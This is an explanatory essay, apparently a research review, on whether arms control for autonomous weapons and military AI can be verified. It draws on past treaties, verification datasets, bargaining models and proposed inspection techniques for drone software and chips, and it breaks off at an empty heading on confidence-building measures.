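| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research, in practice voluntarily | No official body | Consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council |
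| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Nothing that the protocol requires | No official body | Nothing under the protocol itself |
| Anti-personnel landmine convention (1997) | Stockpiles, mined areas and progress in destroying them, every year | Landmine Monitor, run by campaigners | Ask for clarification, then seek a vote to send a fact-finding mission |
| Cluster munition convention (2008) | Stockpiles, contaminated areas and progress in destroying them, every year | Cluster Munition Monitor, run by campaigners | Ask for clarification and raise the matter at a meeting of the parties |

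The two monitors do some of the work that inspectors do under other treaties. Their researchers compare governments' reports with news coverage, photographs and evidence from people who clear mines, then publish the results by country. They have no right to enter military depots, so they are much better at documenting use than at finding hidden stocks.

The cluster munition convention was negotiated outside the CCW because the parties to the CCW could not agree on a ban. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe how a group of states began separate talks in 2007, known as the Oslo Process. These states committed to the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. Wan and colleagues put the number of signatories at 111 and recommend the same route for autonomous weapons. However, the process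 did not produce inspections, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. The Oslo Process is good evidence that a coalition can write a ban without consensus, but weaker evidence that the ban will restrain the states with the most weapons.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk.

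Wan and colleagues fear that military AI, like biological weapons, will end up with signed treaties and voluntary reports but no verification. They add that the same major powers that blocked the biological protocol now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. This describes the United States, whose rejection ended the protocol talks, better than it describes the other powers. But their comparison of the technologies is reasonable, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe with the equipment it uses for vaccines, much as a programmer can adapt a logistics model for targeting.

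### What counts of treaties can and cannot show

These cases can be compared with many others using *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a database of arms control agreements since 1817 kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The Centre dates the first release to June 2024, and the database now covers 129 agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Arms Control Tool* (2026). In April 2026, about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing the data, and several teams later published short articles. Because they worked quickly, their figures are best read as rough patterns.

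Wan and colleagues sorted 128 of the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, inspectors have access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies their reports. At the third, parties can only consult one another. The fourth and largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight. The team also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

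The 40 percent is a share of agreements, although a heading in the article calls it a share of "all regulated weapons". A minor declaration from the nineteenth century therefore counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The categories are also loose. The article describes the highest level as verification by an independent body, yet its examples include the INF Treaty, whose two parties inspected each other.

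Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at who carries out inspections, examining 99 verification mechanisms, such as the right to a certain kind of inspection, in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more parties, an institution such as the OPCW supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases, about ten times the rate in two-state treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

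A treaty with many parties can rely on them to inspect one another instead of having its own agency. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that states did this in 53 percent of the multilateral cases among the same 99 mechanisms. The Antarctic Treaty works this way. States negotiating over autonomous weapons could begin with mutual inspections, although those with few experts of their own would then depend on what others chose to tell them.

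The bilateral figure of 95 percent may also be less informative than it seems. It is based on 61 mechanisms, and a detailed treaty such as New START can contribute several of them. Many of the 61 probably come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the figure may largely reflect the practices of those two rivals. The two teams also disagree about how many treaties the 99 mechanisms come from, with one giving 33 and the other 31.

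*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, how much inspectors may see and whether a state can refuse an inspection. START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, scored highest at 58.69. New START scored 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions.

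The team chose the weight given to each feature, and some of the results are odd. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores 18.82, higher than the 17.35 for the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers visit any station at any time. An online tool lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts.

These figures describe what negotiators wrote into the agreements, not whether verification worked. New START would get the same score for 2019, when inspectors were visiting bases, as for 2022, when they were not. The INF Treaty has a high score even though the United States missed the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe.

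Comparing how often states break verified and unverified treaties would not settle the matter either. States tend to insist on inspectors when they expect cheating and think it would be dangerous. A well-verified treaty could therefore have more known violations than an unverified ban on a weapon nobody wants, because its parties are more tempted to cheat and inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. To measure what inspections achieve, researchers would need to know how the same states would have behaved without them.

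*Who Watches the Watchers?* separately coded the 128 agreements for the rights of inspected states. It reports that agreements with more authority to monitor also placed heavier burdens on the parties, but did not give them correspondingly more power to challenge findings. This could be a serious gap in a treaty on software, where a false alarm may be hard to disprove.

### Why states keep some bans that nobody verifies

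*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reviews attempts at arms control since ancient times. It concludes that formal verification is not essential, as long as states have some way to observe whether their rivals comply. It gives the most weight to a weapon's military value, since states rarely give up a weapon that offers a critical advantage.

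Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, so an army can still incapacitate enemy soldiers in much the same way. The ban's effect is hard to judge, because states might have built few blinding lasers anyway.

Stigma can keep states from using a banned weapon even when it is useful. Gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and worsen their aim, yet most states do not use it. CNAS traces the revulsion at gas partly to ancient prohibitions on poison and admits that such feelings are not always logical. Its example is the laser ban, since losing one's sight is arguably a lesser harm than death.

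Fear of retaliation has also encouraged compliance. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. CNAS thinks this fear restrains armies in wartime more than legal obligations do. This restraint depends on each side being able to tell when the other has broken the rule.

Landmines and cluster munitions often leave evidence on the ground. A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets, and some fail to explode. A deminer can photograph an unexploded bomblet and identify the model, and a campaigner can publish the picture without any government's permission. The use of these weapons is therefore fairly visible, though observers learn little about stockpiles this way.

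These supports can weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine convention in 2025 and 2026, when the threat from Russia made mines seem more valuable to them, and inspections would not have prevented their withdrawal.

### Do autonomous weapons share these features?

Autonomous weapons have much more military value than blinding lasers. A drone that can choose its own target can still attack when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can send out many at once. A state that gave them up could use remotely controlled drones instead, much as armies use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers. But remotely controlled drones are a poor substitute when the enemy is jamming radio links, which is when autonomy is most useful.

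Autonomous weapons carry some stigma, as the campaign against "killer robots" and the large votes at the United Nations suggest. But an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can use the same explosive and cause the same wounds. Critics object to how the decision to attack was made, which a photograph of the victim cannot show. Stigma might attach more easily to autonomous weapons that target people than to those that target radars. If so, a ban on the first kind, which the ICRC proposes, is more likely to last than a general ban.

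Autonomous weapons do worst on visibility, because wreckage might show what sensors and processor a drone carried but usually not whether an operator approved the strike. The difficulty of detecting violations also weakens the fear of retaliation. If states A and B both promise to keep an operator in charge of every strike, A cannot be sure whether B is keeping its promise. A may then let its own drones strike without approval on suspicion alone, or B may break the promise because it expects never to be caught.

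A ban is also easier to keep when its rule is simple. CNAS finds that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing allowed some uses, and they collapsed in wartime. The CCW text also allows autonomous weapons under conditions such as limits on targets, area and duration. Complicated rules have worked in treaties such as New START, but these had two parties and applied to weapons in peacetime.

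For technologies that are still changing, CNAS recommends basing a ban on a weapon's intended purpose, as the blinding laser protocol does, because technical details go out of date. The characterisation that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026 is instead based on what a weapon can do. It therefore covers any drone with an autonomous mode, including many that armies already own and would be reluctant to give up.

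## Why do states accept inspection of some weapons and refuse it for others?

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, let American inspectors live beside a missile factory for a total of thirteen years, but talks on inspecting biological laboratories collapsed in 2001. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state may refuse inspection even if it means to comply, because inspectors could learn things that would help an enemy attack it.

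### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on its militaries in 2016. In principle, rivals could save money by negotiating the settlement that an arms race would eventually force on them. They seldom do, and fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why, because a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect wherever it likes.

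This access also exposes other secrets. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may learn how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore needs inspections that catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman model this with two states. In the following example, state A wants to inspect state B, which might arm. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the model's small discount for future gains.

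Suppose that everything in dispute between A and B is worth 100. If they fight or race to arm now, A can expect 85 and B can expect 5, and the conflict destroys the remaining 10. A deal would save those 10, which A can offer B as a reward for not arming. With a new weapon, however, B could expect 85 from a conflict instead of 5. A secret attempt to build one costs B 1 and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before A next has a chance to react. B's expected gain from trying is

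0.1 × (85 − 5) − 1 = 7.

B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the weapon, or if it fails and A detects it. Let *p* be the chance that A detects a failed attempt. B will comply if

(0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 10 ≥ 7,

so *p* has to be at least two-thirds. If A's satellites were that good, the two states could sign a treaty without inspections. If the satellites would catch only three attempts in ten, B has to let inspectors in.

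Now suppose that inspections would raise *p* to 0.8, but would also reveal enough about B's defences to raise A's expected share of a conflict from 85 to 90, at B's expense. B could instead expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 12 to B (a 10 percent chance of 85 plus a 90 percent chance of 5, minus the cost of 1). The deal would have to give A at least 90 and B at least 12, which is more than the 100 available. If the inspections raised A's share to only 87, both states could gain from the deal.

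In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain from a new weapon. Coe and Vaynman argue that this holds even if A would respond slowly to B's arming, since A would respond just as slowly without a deal.

That conclusion depends on A learning of the attempt almost at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that pause AI development, finds that a country that secretly advances can end up better off than if it had complied, even if monitoring exposes it. If the cheat starts six months behind, and the leader needs three months to notice and two more to restart its own work, the lead could shrink to a month.

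The model also assumes that A never sees a violation where there is none. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. A treaty on software could have a high rate because innocent updates can look like cheating.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit both, since the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the weapons programmes. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the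 United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies could see it. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted such inspections partly because its safety depended on hiding how dangerously low its stocks of war material were, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

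In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The treaty became possible once negotiators narrowed the inspections, for example by limiting permanent monitoring to one factory on each side. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspection after deciding that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power.

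This last detail is a problem for the theory because the Soviet Union's secrets were much the same as before, but its leaders now thought that exposing them mattered less. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, it is hard to measure before a negotiation succeeds or fails. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign. Some then accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

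### Missile silos and fermenters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states build and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and if integration is high, they will learn more about other things while they look.

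Missiles in silos are easy to distinguish from space rockets, and observing them reveals little about the rest of an army because long-range rockets have few uses. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets with the same boosters from the same facilities. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the larger space rockets still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Two changes probably helped. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to an estimate in which American intelligence stressed the physical differences between the rockets.

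Fermenters are poor candidates for inspection. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors would have to look closely at what is inside, and the surrounding plant may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies on how easily their military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how deeply they are integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. States have almost never reached agreements on technologies that are hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". The one exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

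Their sorting is not entirely consistent. They give modern biological and chemical technology the same scores: hard to distinguish, little used by armies and widely used by industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in a group with better prospects, where they count the Chemical Weapons Convention as a success. The two variables therefore do not explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. The chemical treaty also shows that states can agree to inspect a technology that industry uses widely.

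### Where does military AI fit?

Vaynman and Volpe scored drones but not AI. They put drones since 2006 in the dead zone, because many military drones look like civilian ones and both kinds have many uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face a further problem, since its inspectors would have to tell one armed drone from another. Their framework can still be applied by asking how easily inspectors could separate permitted from forbidden uses:

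| Technology | Can inspectors tell what is forbidden? | What else might they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Usually, even from a satellite | Little beyond the missile force |
| Fermenters | Only by close examination | Commercial recipes and processes |
| Autonomous drones | Not from the airframe | How the drone finds targets, and so how to fool it |
| Military decision-support models | Not from any physical feature | Intelligence sources, war plans and the supplier's technology |
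| Large data centres | They can find the site and count chips, but not see what runs there | Commercial research, intelligence work and total computing capacity |

Decision-support models, which sort intelligence or suggest targets and plans to officers, look like the hardest case. They can run on ordinary computers, and the same model may also write business reports. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between defence contractors and commercial AI companies, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An inspector of a military system could therefore see a company's most valuable product. Even full access might not be enough to verify compliance, since Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for explaining a model's inner workings cannot yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept.

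Data centres are more promising. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centres and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but warns that such research needs relatively few chips. How well inspection would work depends on what the treaty restricts. Inspectors could check a limit on the number of chips at a site much as they count missiles. To check a ban on training military models there, they would need to know what each chip was doing, which puts the site close to the dead zone.

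Vaynman and Volpe forecast that controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. States would then monitor the effects of actions, but could respond only after the damage was done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. However, it argues that a limit on developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could work even with an imperfect balance between transparency and security.

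### How many inspections are enough?

Any inspections that both sides can accept will leave some chance of undetected cheating. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces American arguments over that risk through the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary of this history, instruments can show how likely an observer is to miss a violation, but political leaders decide how much risk to tolerate.

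The best-known case is the attempt in the early 1960s to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the United States at first usually asked for 20 visits a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That number later fell to between eight and ten. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

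The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the Americans had already accepted about three inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to two informal conversations in which the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had no interpreter. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten.

Twenty visits a year, at one visit for every five unidentified tremors, implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would then have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31 percent chance, and twenty a 68 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, the calculation gives no reason to accept a 31 percent chance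 but reject a 14 percent chance as inadequate.

American officials disagreed about a nuclear test ban because they weighed the risk of cheating against different things. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a world without a ban would be more dangerous than one with an imperfectly verified ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted the verification, but they also wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons. Critics could point to real technical uncertainties, such as whether a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. They tended to assume that this would be easy, while supporters of a ban stressed the difficulty.

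Coe and Vaynman think such domestic quarrels are hard to settle only because the trade-off keeps each side from offering enough access to satisfy the other's sceptics. Khrushchev's behaviour fits their view, since he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Joint Chiefs fit it less well, because they would still have wanted to test even with more inspections.

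In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so it needed no inspections.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better instruments could make such disputes worse when they concern AI. His example is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. To check compliance, a technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive records of how each side used its chips.

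The software that searches those records for an undeclared training run could also uncover other information about a country's AI work. Regular reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable the country's computing supply is. An analyst could combine the records with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to estimate when a new model will be ready. A rival that obtained the records could also analyse them again years later with better AI.

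Daley expects a state that fears spying to share less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state who dislike the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying, so a better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, list better sensing technology among the things that make arms control easier. They mean sensors a state uses on its own, such as satellites, which can make inspections unnecessary. Daley worries mostly about data a state has to hand over. AI could improve both kinds of monitoring, so its overall effect on a treaty may depend on how much the parties can check without each other's help.

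The main reply to Daley is that inspectors could collect much less information. Ben Harack (2026) argues in Lawfare that new verification tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Baker likewise expects privacy-preserving methods to resolve most of chip users' concerns, if developers can make them secure. He points out that states have accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive uranium centrifuge designs, given enough precautions. In the invented example above, such methods would raise A's chance of detecting cheating while leaving its expected share of a conflict close to 85.

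Inspections can be designed to limit what they reveal. One precedent in arms control is a chemical analyser that shows inspectors only the substances relevant to the treaty. The argument for limited inspection is most convincing for rules that inspectors can check with a few short answers. For example, an annual yes or no on whether a data centre exceeded a training limit reveals far less than an hourly log of its chips, which would contain 8,760 entries. The argument is less convincing for rules on human control of weapons, where an inspector might need records of many separate attacks.

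Daley accepts that narrower measurements would help. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. But he notes that researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in only six limited verification tasks, which is far less than protecting a whole treaty against a foreign intelligence service would require. Such methods also would not settle how much uncertainty is acceptable, and a state that receives only yes-or-no answers may face more doubts at home.

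Daley proposes that experts test possible verification systems before governments commit to positions, measuring what the systems detect and what information they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley thinks work on AI would have to move much faster, and suggests starting with national or unofficial exercises.

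## Can inspectors tell whether a weapon is autonomous?

Suppose A and B have agreed on how much access to allow, and B lets an inspector from A examine one of its 200 declared drones. B has promised that no drone will fire without an operator's order. The inspector can learn a lot about the aircraft but little about whether B is keeping that promise.

### Examining a declared drone

The inspector can see from the airframe whether the drone is armed. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists the visible signs as bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings that hold weapons under a wing or fuselage). Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, supports a ban on autonomous weapons. The serial number shows whether B declared the drone, but neither the number nor the airframe shows whether the drone can attack without an operator.

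The sensors add little evidence, because a human operator and a targeting program both need a camera to find a target. The processor is slightly more informative. A powerful AI chip could run a targeting model, but B may have installed it for navigation. Some armed drones already take off, land and follow a route by themselves while a person controls the weapons.

The communications link tells an inspector most when it is missing. A drone without a radio receiver cannot receive commands after launch, so if it is designed to search an area for targets, it must select them itself. A working radio proves only that an operator could control the drone.

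A weapon's software determines whether it needs an outside command to attack, but the same program may allow attacks both with and without one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Such a drone may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. The inspector would need to know which setting the inspected state intends to use in a war.

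If B's test records showed that it had repeatedly flown its drones against dummy tanks with the radio switched off, A would have strong evidence of an autonomous mode. However, B chooses which records to hand over, and complete records would be sensitive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A could use a record of that failure to decide where to fight B.

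### Why reading the software is not enough

Letting an inspector read a drone's code would expose how the drone finds its targets, and the inspector might still not understand the code. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that even clear, well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and that its owner may deliberately obscure it. Machine-learning models are even harder to interpret, since no programmer can explain them line by line.

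A clean inspection result also may not last. Altmann points out that soon after the inspection, B could upload software that allows autonomous attack. This undermines the random checks that work for hardware. If B has physically converted 20 of its 200 drones, each visit gives A another chance to find one. But B could keep the autonomous version on a server and load it onto all 200 just before a war. Until then, A would find nothing even if it examined every drone.

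Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting the permitted code into read-only memory or building it into a special-purpose chip. To change the code, B would then have to open each aircraft and replace a part, which would take time, and an inspector might notice. The drawback for B is that it could no longer send out an update to fix a fault or respond to new enemy jamming.

### Can the AI reach the trigger?

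In a 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection less intrusive by limiting what the inspector checks. The inspector would determine only whether any AI on board the drone could give the order to fire, not how that AI works.

A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, which often run separate programs. Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, B would open the weapon-release subsystem to inspectors as a "verification zone". B could keep most of the others closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. Inspectors would then trace every route by which an instruction can reach the weapons. If a route starts in a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out AI control. The drone passes if every instruction comes from a person and passes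 only through open subsystems without AI.

B could separate the zones by not wiring them together. It could also use a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts commands only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass coordinates to the weapons but block it from sending the command to fire. The inspector would have to read only the checkpoint and the open zone.

The scheme assumes that states can agree which subsystems carry out the decision to use force, that engineers will keep their secrets out of those subsystems, and that the subsystems can be separated. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected for this, so armies would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new ones. Checkpoints could also slow a weapon down, and opening its code could help hackers.

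Mittelsteadt's treatment of the operating system is a weak point. It would stay closed to inspectors because states guard it carefully. But an operating system normally controls the memory of every program it runs, so one that inspectors can't examine could tamper with a checkpoint that exists only in software. A checkpoint with its own wiring and processor would be safer.

The inspector would also have to examine the control station. A remotely controlled drone receives legitimate orders to fire by radio, and a computer at B's base could send the same orders automatically, so inspecting the aircraft alone would not show whether a person gave them.

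Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors look for AI chips if states refuse any software inspection. A weapon-release subsystem that has no such chip, and no connection to one elsewhere, is probably not under AI control. Mittelsteadt calls this method blunt and recommends it as a first pass. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. The method works better for large, expensive systems that need fast reactions, but more efficient models could make it less reliable there too.

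### Keeping an approved weapon unchanged

Mittelsteadt proposes three ways to detect changes after an inspection. The simplest is to compare hashes of the code at each visit, which can cover the closed subsystems too. But every routine bug fix would change the hash and look like tampering until someone checked it. A matching hash would also not help with a loitering munition whose approved code already contains both modes.

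Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and later compare it with the code on the drone. But Mittelsteadt cites an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best obfuscation techniques of the time took about a day to crack. The inspecting state would also have a working copy of the other state's software, which it could search for weaknesses.

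The third method uses the faint electromagnetic signals that computers emit as they run. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern and alert inspectors when the signals differ from it, without reading any code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But wear on the circuits changes the signals, and jamming or nearby power lines can interfere with them. A sensor with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. If the sensor on each of B's 200 drones wrongly reported a change on one day in a hundred, A would receive about two false alarms a day.

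*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses tamper-resistant devices, called flexHEGs, that could verify what an AI chip is doing or stop it from breaking a rule. The report is mainly about data centres, but it considers adding the devices to drones to show that a person is in the loop. A device that only verifies would not stop a state from switching the device off and breaking its promise. One that also enforces the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but the report calls this idea "still quite speculative".

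The report leaves several problems open. Someone would have to translate a treaty promise into a rule that a chip can check. B must also be unable to swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war starts, and A would need to confirm this without learning too much about the rest of the drone. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) still leave to future agreement which parts of a military AI system, such as its code, training data or logs, inspectors may see.

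### Rules that inspectors can see

States could avoid most of these difficulties by restricting something visible. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observe that the checks a treaty needs depend partly on how hard it is to tell forbidden systems from permitted ones. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would make the two fairly easy to tell apart, because inspectors would only need to look for weapons and the fittings that carry them. Altmann considers such a ban the best option for both security and verification, but no longer realistic. In 2024, Altmann counted about 40 countries that own armed drones, and they will not give them up soon.

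Narrower limits would require armies to give up less. Lamberth and Scharre list size, weight, power, endurance and payload among the features that are easy to observe and hard to change. But their example, a ban on all small armed drones, would be hard to verify. INF inspectors could search any space large enough to hold a missile, which excluded most rooms, whereas a two-kilogram drone fits almost anywhere. Its owner may also be able to arm a civilian model shortly before using it.

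A cap on the total number of drones would limit the damage that autonomous ones could do, without requiring inspectors to tell which drones are autonomous. The report on flexHEGs suggests that states could promise not to build huge drone fleets, and describes this promise as relatively easy to verify. It also raises the question of how to stop a large civilian fleet from being converted for war.

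Rules on behaviour come closer to what worries people. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, rules for how autonomous warships act near other vessels, or for how an armed system signals that it is about to escalate. Other ships could watch whether a warship follows such rules, and its owner could keep the algorithm secret. But this works only for behaviour that others can observe, and a software update could change that behaviour overnight.

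| Rule | What inspectors or observers check | What the rule misses | What states give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Guns, bomb bays and hard points | Autonomous modes on crewed ships and aircraft | All their armed drones |
| No small armed drones | Size and weapons | Larger autonomous drones | Small drones under remote control |
| A cap on armed drones | The number at declared bases | Autonomy in any drone under the cap | Drones above the cap |
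| Safe conduct near other forces | Movements and signals | Attacks that nobody observes | Some freedom to manoeuvre |
| No attack without an operator's order | Software, or records of attacks | Little, if inspectors get the access they need | Autonomous attack |

In general, rules that are easier to check from outside also restrict more of the weapons that states mean to permit. A cap on the number of weapons is a partial exception because states could set it near the size of their existing fleets, but it would then do little to restrain autonomy.

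Even when a rule is described as behaviour-based, observers cannot always see whether it applies to a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for weapons that meet two criteria, which they describe as grounded in how systems behave. The weapon must depend on machine learning to work, and the machine learning must help to decide on or advise about lethal force. An outside observer could not confirm either criterion by watching a drone fly. The group also proposes shared testing standards, but each government's own staff would run the tests. The standards could therefore make weapons more reliable without showing a rival that the weapons comply.

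### Registers, visits and exercises

States that keep their armed drones could still declare them. The closest precedent is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares its verification measures to those of nuclear arms control. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), covers similar weapons without limiting them. In 2024, Altmann described the CFE Treaty as defunct and the Vienna Document as still valid.

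Under both agreements, states exchanged photographs of each type of weapon, along with the weight and main gun calibre of tanks. Altmann would extend this to remotely controlled weapons and add their size. B's entry for each drone could then include its type, serial number, base and a photograph. It could also list the control stations and a hash of the approved software, though neither agreement offers a precedent for this.

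An exhibition would let A's experts match the entry to a real aircraft. The Vienna Document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to all the others. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests extending this practice to weapons that use AI. For instance, a state could show how an armoured vehicle plans its route, without handing over the algorithm or the training data. The demonstration would familiarise other states with the type of weapon, but the state giving it would decide which functions to show.

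Base inspections could then check the number of drones against the register, and might also turn up indirect evidence of autonomy. If B declares 200 drones but has control stations and trained crews for only 20, A could reasonably ask who will fly the rest. B might answer that most are spares, which an observed exercise would help to test. If B flew 100 drones at once with 20 operators, observers would know that software was doing much of the flying, but not whether it could also fire.

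Altmann wants to require states to accept base inspections and observers at exercises, preferably from an international body like the OPCW. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, expects states to find observation of military activities too sensitive and would start with milder measures.

None of this would reveal drones that B keeps off the register. A would need its own intelligence or a right to inspect undeclared sites, and such rights can go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no one has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

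### Confidence-building measures

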